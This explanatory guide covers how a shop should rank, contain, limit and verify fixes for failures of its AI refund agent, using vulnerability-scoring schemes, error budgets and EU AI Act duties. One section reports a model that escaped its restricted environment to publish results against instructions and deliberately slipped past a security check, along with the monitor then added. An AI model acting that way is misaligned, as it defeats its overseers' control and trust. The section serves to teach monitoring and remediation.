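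The shop can't use EPSS for its agent's mistakes, because EPSS scores only vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, which won't include a fault in one shop's refund agent. EPSS also predicts whether attackers will exploit a vulnerability, but the agent can issue a wrong refund without being attacked. As *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, EPSS leaves out both the impact of an attack and any local safeguards. The shop would still do well to copy its approach, by estimating probabilities from its own runs and checking them against later results.

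SSVC replaces the score with a series of questions that lead to one of four priorities for a fix, which are "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" and "immediate". Under one rule in CERT/CC's *Using SSVC*, a fix can wait for regular maintenance ("scheduled") if attack code is public, the system has some access restrictions, attackers can't automate the attack, and the human impact is medium. People can follow and dispute a rule like this more easily than a decimal score.

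SSVC's main fault for agents is that its first question is whether real attacks have happened, and one reliable report is enough for a yes. Frequency has almost no effect after that. The US cybersecurity agency's version (CISA, 2022) partly accounts for it by treating an attack's impact as partial if the attack has only a low chance of gaining total control. "Low" means the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. This test is useful for agents. If one request in 1,000 makes the refund agent reveal another customer's data, someone who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of success, so the one-in-1,000 chance doesn't count as low.

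SSVC also doesn't account for how much work a repair takes. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Creation* notes that some fixes require small changes and others a large rewrite, but its model ranks fixes only by urgency. CISA records how difficult a fix would be but doesn't use this to set its priority. The one-day repair for duplicate tickets would therefore get no higher priority for being quick.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted CVSS for agents. Its AIVSS scheme, at version 0.8 in March 2026, adds to the CVSS score because an agent can turn a small flaw into a large one:

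uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten traits / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each trait scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The traits include autonomy, access to tools, lasting memory and non-deterministic behaviour. The threat multiplier runs from 0.5 for a theoretical attack to 1 for one already in use. The mitigation factor runs from 0.67 for strong safeguards to 1 for weak ones. In one example, an employee plants false information in an agent's memory. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the trait scores add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06, and the final score is 8.9.

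The scheme counts non-determinism as a trait of the agent but does not account for how often the failure occurs. In this example, rating the agent as fully non-deterministic rather than fully deterministic would add 0.4 points, whether it leaked data in half of its runs or one in 10,000. A safeguard that stopped 999 leaks in 1,000 could lower the score by only a third, a limit that OWASP calls provisional.

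The final scores also bunch together at the top. In the first eight worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 5.8 to 9.4, but the final scores range from 8.9 to 10.0, and seven count as critical. OWASP advises users to treat scores within the same band as equal, which leaves those seven tied.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, an unfinished draft, replaces the formula with a decision table for agents. Its inputs are the state of exploitation, the agent's autonomy and how much damage it could do. Suppose the shop treated every observed failure as an active exploit, rated its agent a "specialist", and judged the effects of leaks to be significant and those of other failures to be contained. Leaks would need immediate action, while wrong refunds and duplicate tickets would tie at "out-of-cycle".

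Established schemes for ranking security vulnerabilities often disagree. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study of 600 vulnerabilities in which only 5 appeared in the top 100 of all four systems compared, which included CVSS, EPSS and SSVC. They conclude that a combination of scores may work better. But a combination would still leave out the violation rate, which the shop can measure for itself. Ratings are more useful where the shop has no defensible rate or can't put a price on the harm.

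### Harm that nobody can undo

Expected loss works as a guide when losses are small enough to average out. The shop can recover from a bad month of 40-dollar refunds, but not from bankruptcy. Suppose a fault has a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of causing a 400,000-dollar loss that would close the shop. Its expected loss is 400 dollars a month, less than half that of the duplicate tickets. But if the monthly chance stays the same, the chance that the shop closes within five years is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or nearly 6%.

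The expected loss also depends on whose losses the shop counts. If the agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, the shop might pay 5,000 dollars in compensation and legal fees, but the customer suffers most of the harm, which no payment can reverse.

CISA's decision tree gives more weight to such harms. If the effects on people's well-being could be irreversible, the combined rating for mission and well-being is high even when the affected software plays a minor role. But its definition of irreversible harm is meant for national infrastructure and covers cases such as multiple deaths or the collapse of an electoral or financial system, so a leaked address would not qualify. The shop needs its own shorter list, with items such as exposed addresses, deleted records with no backup, and payments it can't recall.

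In CISA's tree, a flaw that nobody has exploited and that has no public attack code never reaches the top level, "Act", even if its rating for well-being is high. CISA also doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer, and instead uses the most reasonable assumption from past events, which is a weak basis for judging a harm that has never happened. The draft table for agents is stricter. If a highly autonomous agent could threaten a whole organisation, it calls for immediate action even before the first attack.

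If irreversible harm always came first, the engineers could spend the whole year on events with a one-in-a-million chance, because someone can imagine an irreversible outcome for almost any fault. Separating containment from repair is more practical. The shop can limit what the agent can do in the dangerous cases straight away, often in a day, and then rank the longer repair by the risk that remains.

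### A rising rate against a steady one

Suppose wrong refunds cost a steady 4,000 dollars a month, while a new gift-card fraud costs 500 dollars this month and doubles every month. Suppose also that each repair would take the same time and remove the same share of the loss. One reason to fix the fraud first is that, at this rate, it will cost more per month than the refunds in four months.

Which failure to fix first depends on how long the other would have to wait. Over the next three months, the fraud would cost 3,500 dollars and the refunds 12,000, so the engineers should fix the refunds first if they can return to the fraud within a few months. Over six months, the fraud would cost 31,500 dollars and the refunds 24,000, so they should fix the fraud first if they can change the agent only twice a year. In general, the shop should compare what each failure mode would cost between now and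 the date when the engineers could get to it if they fixed the other first.

Acting earlier can make sense if a spreading fault may become harder to repair, as when wrong decisions accumulate in the agent's memory or customers tell each other about a trick that works. It can also make sense if the shop has reason to doubt that the second repair will ever happen.

A small rise can easily be chance, so the trend needs evidence. A rise deserves more weight if it sets off one of the shop's alarms or has a known mechanism. The fraud also can't keep doubling forever, because it can't exceed the value of the gift-card orders. Comparing forecasts with and without the doubling will show whether the order of fixes depends on the trend.

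The ranking needs regular updates. In a study of EPSS that Hellsten and colleagues cite, the scores of an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed each day over 360 days, and were more than three times as likely to rise as to fall. Medium-severity vulnerabilities had the highest proportion of increases, so an operator who dismissed them and never rechecked them would have missed some that became attractive to attackers.

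### Choosing a remedy

Most failure modes have several possible remedies, each with its own days of work and expected reduction.

| Remedy | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback to an earlier version | Quickly reverses a fault that an update introduced | Brings back older faults, and can't help with a constant flaw |
| Narrower permissions | Limit the damage whatever the cause | Block some legitimate work |
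| Fixed rule in code | Gives the same result every time | Covers only conditions that a program can check |
| Required approval | Suits cases that need judgement | Delays customers, and reviewers miss violations |
| Prompt change | Takes minutes to write and is easy to undo | Makes the violation less likely without preventing it, and may change other behaviour |
| Retraining | Can change a habit that is hard to put into a rule | Takes long, costs a lot and may change unrelated behaviour |

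A rollback is a good first response when a violation rate jumps straight after an update. OpenAI used one to begin undoing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days. A rollback won't help with the shop's data leaks if they have been happening since release. CERT/CC also warns that rollbacks can reintroduce vulnerabilities an organisation has already repaired, so the shop should check what the update fixed.

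For the thirty-day limit, a rule in code is clearly better than a line in the prompt. The payment tool can compare two dates and reject a late claim regardless of how the customer words it or how long the conversation has lasted, whereas an agent may stop obeying a prohibition in its prompt as the conversation gets longer. A prompt change is still worth trying where the rule involves judgement, such as when to ask a customer for a photo. Someone also has to maintain the code. If the shop extends its refund period to sixty days and nobody updates the tool, it will reject every valid claim made after day thirty.

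Approval is quick to build but takes staff time every month. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers showed that it also protects less than it appears to. The shop should reserve approval for a few payments or messages where a mistake would be serious and no program can detect it.

A company that rents its model usually cannot retrain it, although some suppliers offer limited retraining. Retraining is slow even for a company that trains its own models, and it produces a different agent, which needs a new baseline.

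When a flaw is dangerous because of the agent's freedom to act, OWASP recommends restricting that freedom before repairing the flaw. Its examples include less autonomy, fewer tools, shorter memory and more human oversight. To reduce the data leaks, the shop could let the email tool send only to the address on the customer's order. Suppose this change takes one day and stops 80% of leaks, but 200 customers a month who have changed their address now need help from staff, at 5 dollars each. The restriction averts 8,000 dollars a month and costs 1,000, so it saves 7,000 dollars a month for one day of work. That is seven times as much per day of work as the original five-day repair.

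The restriction also changes the ranking. CERT/CC notes that a successful mitigation can lower the priority of further work, sometimes so far that the full repair is no longer necessary. At the shop, leaks would fall from 2 a month to 0.4 and cost 2,000 dollars. If the five-day repair halved what was left, it would avert 200 dollars per day of work, less than the ticket repair at 900 or the refund repair at 280. If somebody later lets the agent write to any address again, perhaps because customers complained, the leaks will return to the top of the list.

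## Setting limits, assigning responsibility and checking a fix

Restricting the refund agent's email tool costs the shop about 1,000 dollars a month in staff time, and stopping refunds would cost far more. Managers who don't weigh these costs until an incident is under way can easily persuade themselves to wait. The shop should decide beforehand how many violations will lead to an investigation, a restriction or a shutdown, and who may order each.

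Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at NIST's workshops were still looking for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. The practitioners also asked who is responsible for remediating an incident, and who can act when monitoring finds something.

### Limits for the refund agent

Suppose the shop decides that it can tolerate 150 wrong refunds a month, or 0.75% of cases. The random sample of 400 trajectories can't enforce this limit, because it would contain three wrong refunds on average at the limit and two at the usual rate. The flagged runs are a better gauge. Staff who read all of them normally find about 80 of the month's 100 wrong refunds, so finding 120 suggests a total of about 150. (This assumes that the judge still catches 80% of them and that the staff recognise what they read.)

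| Trigger | Response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff find 100 wrong refunds in a month | Investigation: engineers check the version log and replay the late claims | Engineer on duty |
| Staff find 120 wrong refunds in a month | Restriction: every flagged refund waits for approval | Head of customer service |
| One confirmed case of irreversible harm | Shutdown of the tool involved | Anyone on duty |
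| The agent works around a safeguard, or causes irreversible harm in a way nobody can explain | Shutdown of the agent | Anyone on duty |

If the agent had not changed, the count would reach 100 by chance in about 1.7% of months, and practically never reach 120. If wrong refunds doubled, the count would reach 120 in more than 99.9% of months. The count can only rise during a month, so staff can act on the day it reaches a limit without causing more false alarms.

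Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it. The agent handles about 125 cases per working hour, so if staff had to take them over at 5 dollars each, an hour's stop would cost 625 dollars. A data leak costs 5,000 dollars, so the stop is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-eight chance of preventing one. A junior employee can make that judgement faster than a committee. A named manager can decide later whether to restart the agent, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

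### Error budgets

The allowance of 150 wrong refunds is an *error budget*, an idea from the engineering of large online services. According to *Embracing Risk*, product managers at Google set a target for the share of requests that should succeed in a quarter, and a monitoring system measures the actual share. The difference is the remaining budget, and developers may release new versions while some is left. If the target is 99.999%, the service may fail 0.001% of requests, and a fault that causes 0.0002% to fail uses a fifth of the budget.

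*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for a fictional game service. If the service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a postmortem, a written analysis that must include at least one top-priority action. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. For the refund shop, 20% of the budget is 30 wrong refunds, so a bad update that caused 31 would require a postmortem even if the month's total stayed under 150.

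A budget suits minor failures because each 40-dollar loss matters about as much as any other, and because preventing the last few can cost more than the losses themselves. In Google's example, raising the availability of a service with a million dollars of revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about 900 dollars. If the shop cut its wrong refunds from 100 a month to 10, it would save 3,600 dollars a month, so it shouldn't spend 4,000 a month on the extra checks needed to do that. A budget also gives developers who want to release quickly and engineers who want stability a shared number to use when they disagree. Google adds that this works only if somebody has the authority to stop a launch.

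Halting new releases, the usual penalty, works less well for agents. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes, so a halt removes their main cause. But it doesn't prevent agent problems caused by a supplier's unannounced model update, bad notes in the agent's memory or a change in the customers. In the June figures, late claims tripled and wrong refunds rose to 164 although the agent behaved as before. Halting releases that month would not have helped, but requiring approval for flagged refunds would have prevented most of the loss. The shop should therefore attach a restriction to the budget, and choose the engineers' next work according to the cause. Thurgood's policy similarly requires a team to work on reliability after its own bug, but lets it continue other work after a company-wide network failure.

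### Failures that should have no budget

Google contrasts two faults in an application that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the problem quickly. If the application shows one user's private contacts to another, it is appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate.

A budget for the second kind of fault would make a certain number of leaks acceptable, and developers could use whatever remained of it on a risky release. It would also trigger action too late. The shop's two leaks last month were consistent with an underlying rate of anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 a month, so by the time the count clearly exceeded a small budget, several customers would already have suffered harm that the shop can't reverse.

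With a limit of one leak, the email tool would currently shut down about twice a month, and staff would soon ignore the rule or argue about what counts as a leak. The shop should therefore first restrict the tool to the address on the order. With leaks down to 0.4 a month, the rule would stop the tool once every two or three months. That would still be a nuisance, but people could investigate each case properly.

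### How OpenAI paused and restored a model

OpenAI restricted one of its own models after repeated incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes the model, which the company designed to work unattended on difficult problems for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took actions that nobody had authorised. In one test, the user had told it to report its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle. In another case, the model deliberately got past a security check through steps that could each look acceptable in isolation.

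OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory instead of single actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that all those they missed were of low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

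Other operators could usefully copy this sequence, but its result is hard to judge because OpenAI doesn't say how many incidents led to the pause, how many situations it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught. The model still attempted some unwanted actions in the replay, so the restored system depends partly on the monitor. OpenAI has kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less often. Each adjustment could let more unwanted actions through, which is a reason to repeat the replay.

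The clean record also covers only a few weeks of this internal deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test the same month the company published its account.

### Testing whether a fix worked

Suppose the engineers add the date check to the payment tool, and next month's random sample contains no wrong refunds. The sample contains two on average, so even if the check did nothing, there would be a 13.5% chance (e⁻²) of finding none. That would happen in about one or two months a year. Without any real improvement, two clean months in a row would occur only 1.8% of the time, but the shop would have to wait another month for that evidence.

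A clean month is even weaker evidence that a repair worked if a bad month prompted the repair. After a month with six wrong refunds in the sample, the next month will look better about 98% of the time, whether or not the repair worked.

Replaying a case that used to fail gives stronger evidence. Suppose that one particular late claim led to a wrong payment in 30% of runs. If the repair did nothing, ten runs of that claim would all be clean with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. By the 3/n rule for clean runs, bringing this chance below 5% takes roughly 3/p clean runs if the case used to fail with probability p. The exact numbers are:

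| How often the case failed before | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

Ten clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate has fallen, but they don't show that the fault is gone. If the repair had only reduced failures from 30% to 10%, there would still be a 35% chance of ten clean runs. At 95% confidence, the new failure rate could be as high as 26%.

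The calculation also depends on the 30%. If the engineer saw the claim fail in 3 of 10 runs, the true rate could be as low as 7%, and then ten clean runs would occur about half the time even if the fix did nothing. Running the old and new versions side by side, say 40 times each, is safer. If the old version fails 12 times and the new one never does, only about one random shuffle of the 80 results in 10,000 would put all 12 failures in the old group.

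Running the old version also checks the replay itself. OpenAI notes that its replays might not reproduce the original misbehaviour, partly because engineers can't reconstruct an environment perfectly. If the old version no longer fails in the replay, a clean result from the new version is not evidence that the fix worked.

A repair can also work on one case and fail on similar ones, particularly if it is a line in the prompt written for that case. The shop's 200 late claims are a better test. If the agent used to pay 3% of them wrongly and the repair did nothing, the agent would have about a 0.2% chance of handling all 200 without an error. If the repair is a rule in code, the engineer can test it directly with dates on either side of the limit, but should also check whether the agent reaches the same result another way, such as by issuing a gift card when it can't pay a late refund.

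### New failures and gradual release

The fix may also cause harm. If the date check counts from dispatch instead of delivery, it will reject some valid claims. If it wrongly refused 1% of the month's 20,000 cases, 200 customers would not get money they are owed, twice the number of wrong payments the shop set out to prevent. The engineers should rerun the 600 random cases from the baseline and count wrong refusals as well as wrong payments. This test would almost certainly catch a 1% fault, but it would miss a fault that affects 0.1% of cases, or 20 customers a month, more than half the time.

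Because tests miss such faults, it is sensible to release the new version gradually, trying it first on a small part of the usual workload. Google calls this *canarying*. If the shop sends 5% of its cases to the new version, that is 50 per working day. If the new version pays 10% of cases wrongly, the first day would produce five wrong refunds, compared with 100 under a full release.

A week at 5% is 250 cases, in which the old version would make only one or two wrong payments, so a group this small can reveal only large faults. The next step could be a month at 25%, or 5,000 cases. At the old rate, staff reading the flagged runs would find about 20 wrong refunds in this group. If the repair removes 70% of them, staff would find six. If the rate had not changed, they would find six or fewer only about once in 4,000 such months. The shop should assign customers to the two versions at random,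 run both in the same weeks, and recheck the judge on some of the new version's runs.

During the month at 25%, the old version would make about 52 wrong payments that a full release of a good repair would have prevented, costing roughly 2,100 dollars. The shop can accept that loss for refunds, but for data leaks it should keep the email tool restricted for everyone until the tests are over.

After the full release, the shop watches for further failures. If it used to detect m failures a month and the repair did nothing, the probability of detecting none in T months would be e^(−mT). This falls to 5% when mT is 3, so the watching period should last at least 3/m months. For leaks at two a month, that is six weeks. If the restricted email tool has already reduced leaks to 0.4 a month, confirming that a further repair has stopped them takes seven and a half months.

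Some faults need to be watched for longer because they appear only under certain conditions. The team should watch a fix to gift card handling until after Christmas, and a mistake in the agent's memory may take weeks to return after somebody deletes it. Meanwhile, the team should keep the old version ready for a rollback and avoid other changes to the same part of the agent. It can then add the previously failing cases to the second, separately numbered probe set, to catch any later update that brings the fault back.

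### Legal duties and official advice

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this work compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that refunds kettles probably doesn't fall into these categories, but one that decides which customers may buy on credit could.

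The Act divides the monitoring between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 72, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions.

Article 73, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after the provider or deployer learns of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take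 corrective action.

Under Article 73, the provider must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Engineers who rewrite the prompt and clear the memory on the first afternoon could break this rule. They should tell the authorities first, and save a complete copy of the agent, including its memory and logs, before they change anything.

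The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, has postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment or credit assessment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
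| AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when providers have to start monitoring and reporting incidents. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the duties in Chapter III of the Act. That chapter includes the deployer's duty to monitor, but the providers' duties are in Articles 72 and 73, which belong to Chapter IX. *AI Act Documents* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, while Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the amended rules as in force with a grace period. A cautious provider would act as if the duty to report incidents already applied. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the European Commission also has to publish guidance on providers' monitoring plans. The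 Commission has issued a draft guide and a template for incident reports.

NIST's report on monitoring surveys problems and imposes no duties. Rao and colleagues found that practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring methods. Their open questions include how often to monitor a system and what should trigger a new evaluation.

Neither Article 73 nor the NIST report sets a numerical limit on drift. The duty to report under Article 73 begins with an incident, so an agent's violation rate could triple without requiring a report if nobody suffered serious harm. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), researchers at Princeton University, come closest to giving a number in a letter to NIST, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. They suggest that agents working autonomously in critical infrastructure will probably need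 a reliability of 99.9% to 99.999%, which they say no current agent comes close to. For 20,000 cases a month, that range would allow between 20 failures a month and one every five months.

The letter recommends stricter thresholds than these where an agent handles money or where nobody checks its output before it takes effect. It also recommends regular retesting, because suppliers update their models often. It cites IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that ties the permitted probability of a failure to its consequences, and requests similar guidance on agents from NIST. Until such guidance exists, an operator has to choose its own limits and be able to defend them.

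At the NIST workshops, one participant said that many organisations don't check whether users of their models break the terms of service. Others said that thorough monitoring is expensive, that customers have to be willing to pay for it, and that developers work in a culture of moving fast. These accounts help explain why an organisation might not monitor its agents, but they can't show how many organisations do monitor them. For the two smaller workshops, NIST invited only people with insight into monitoring, who are unlikely to be representative of companies that use agents.
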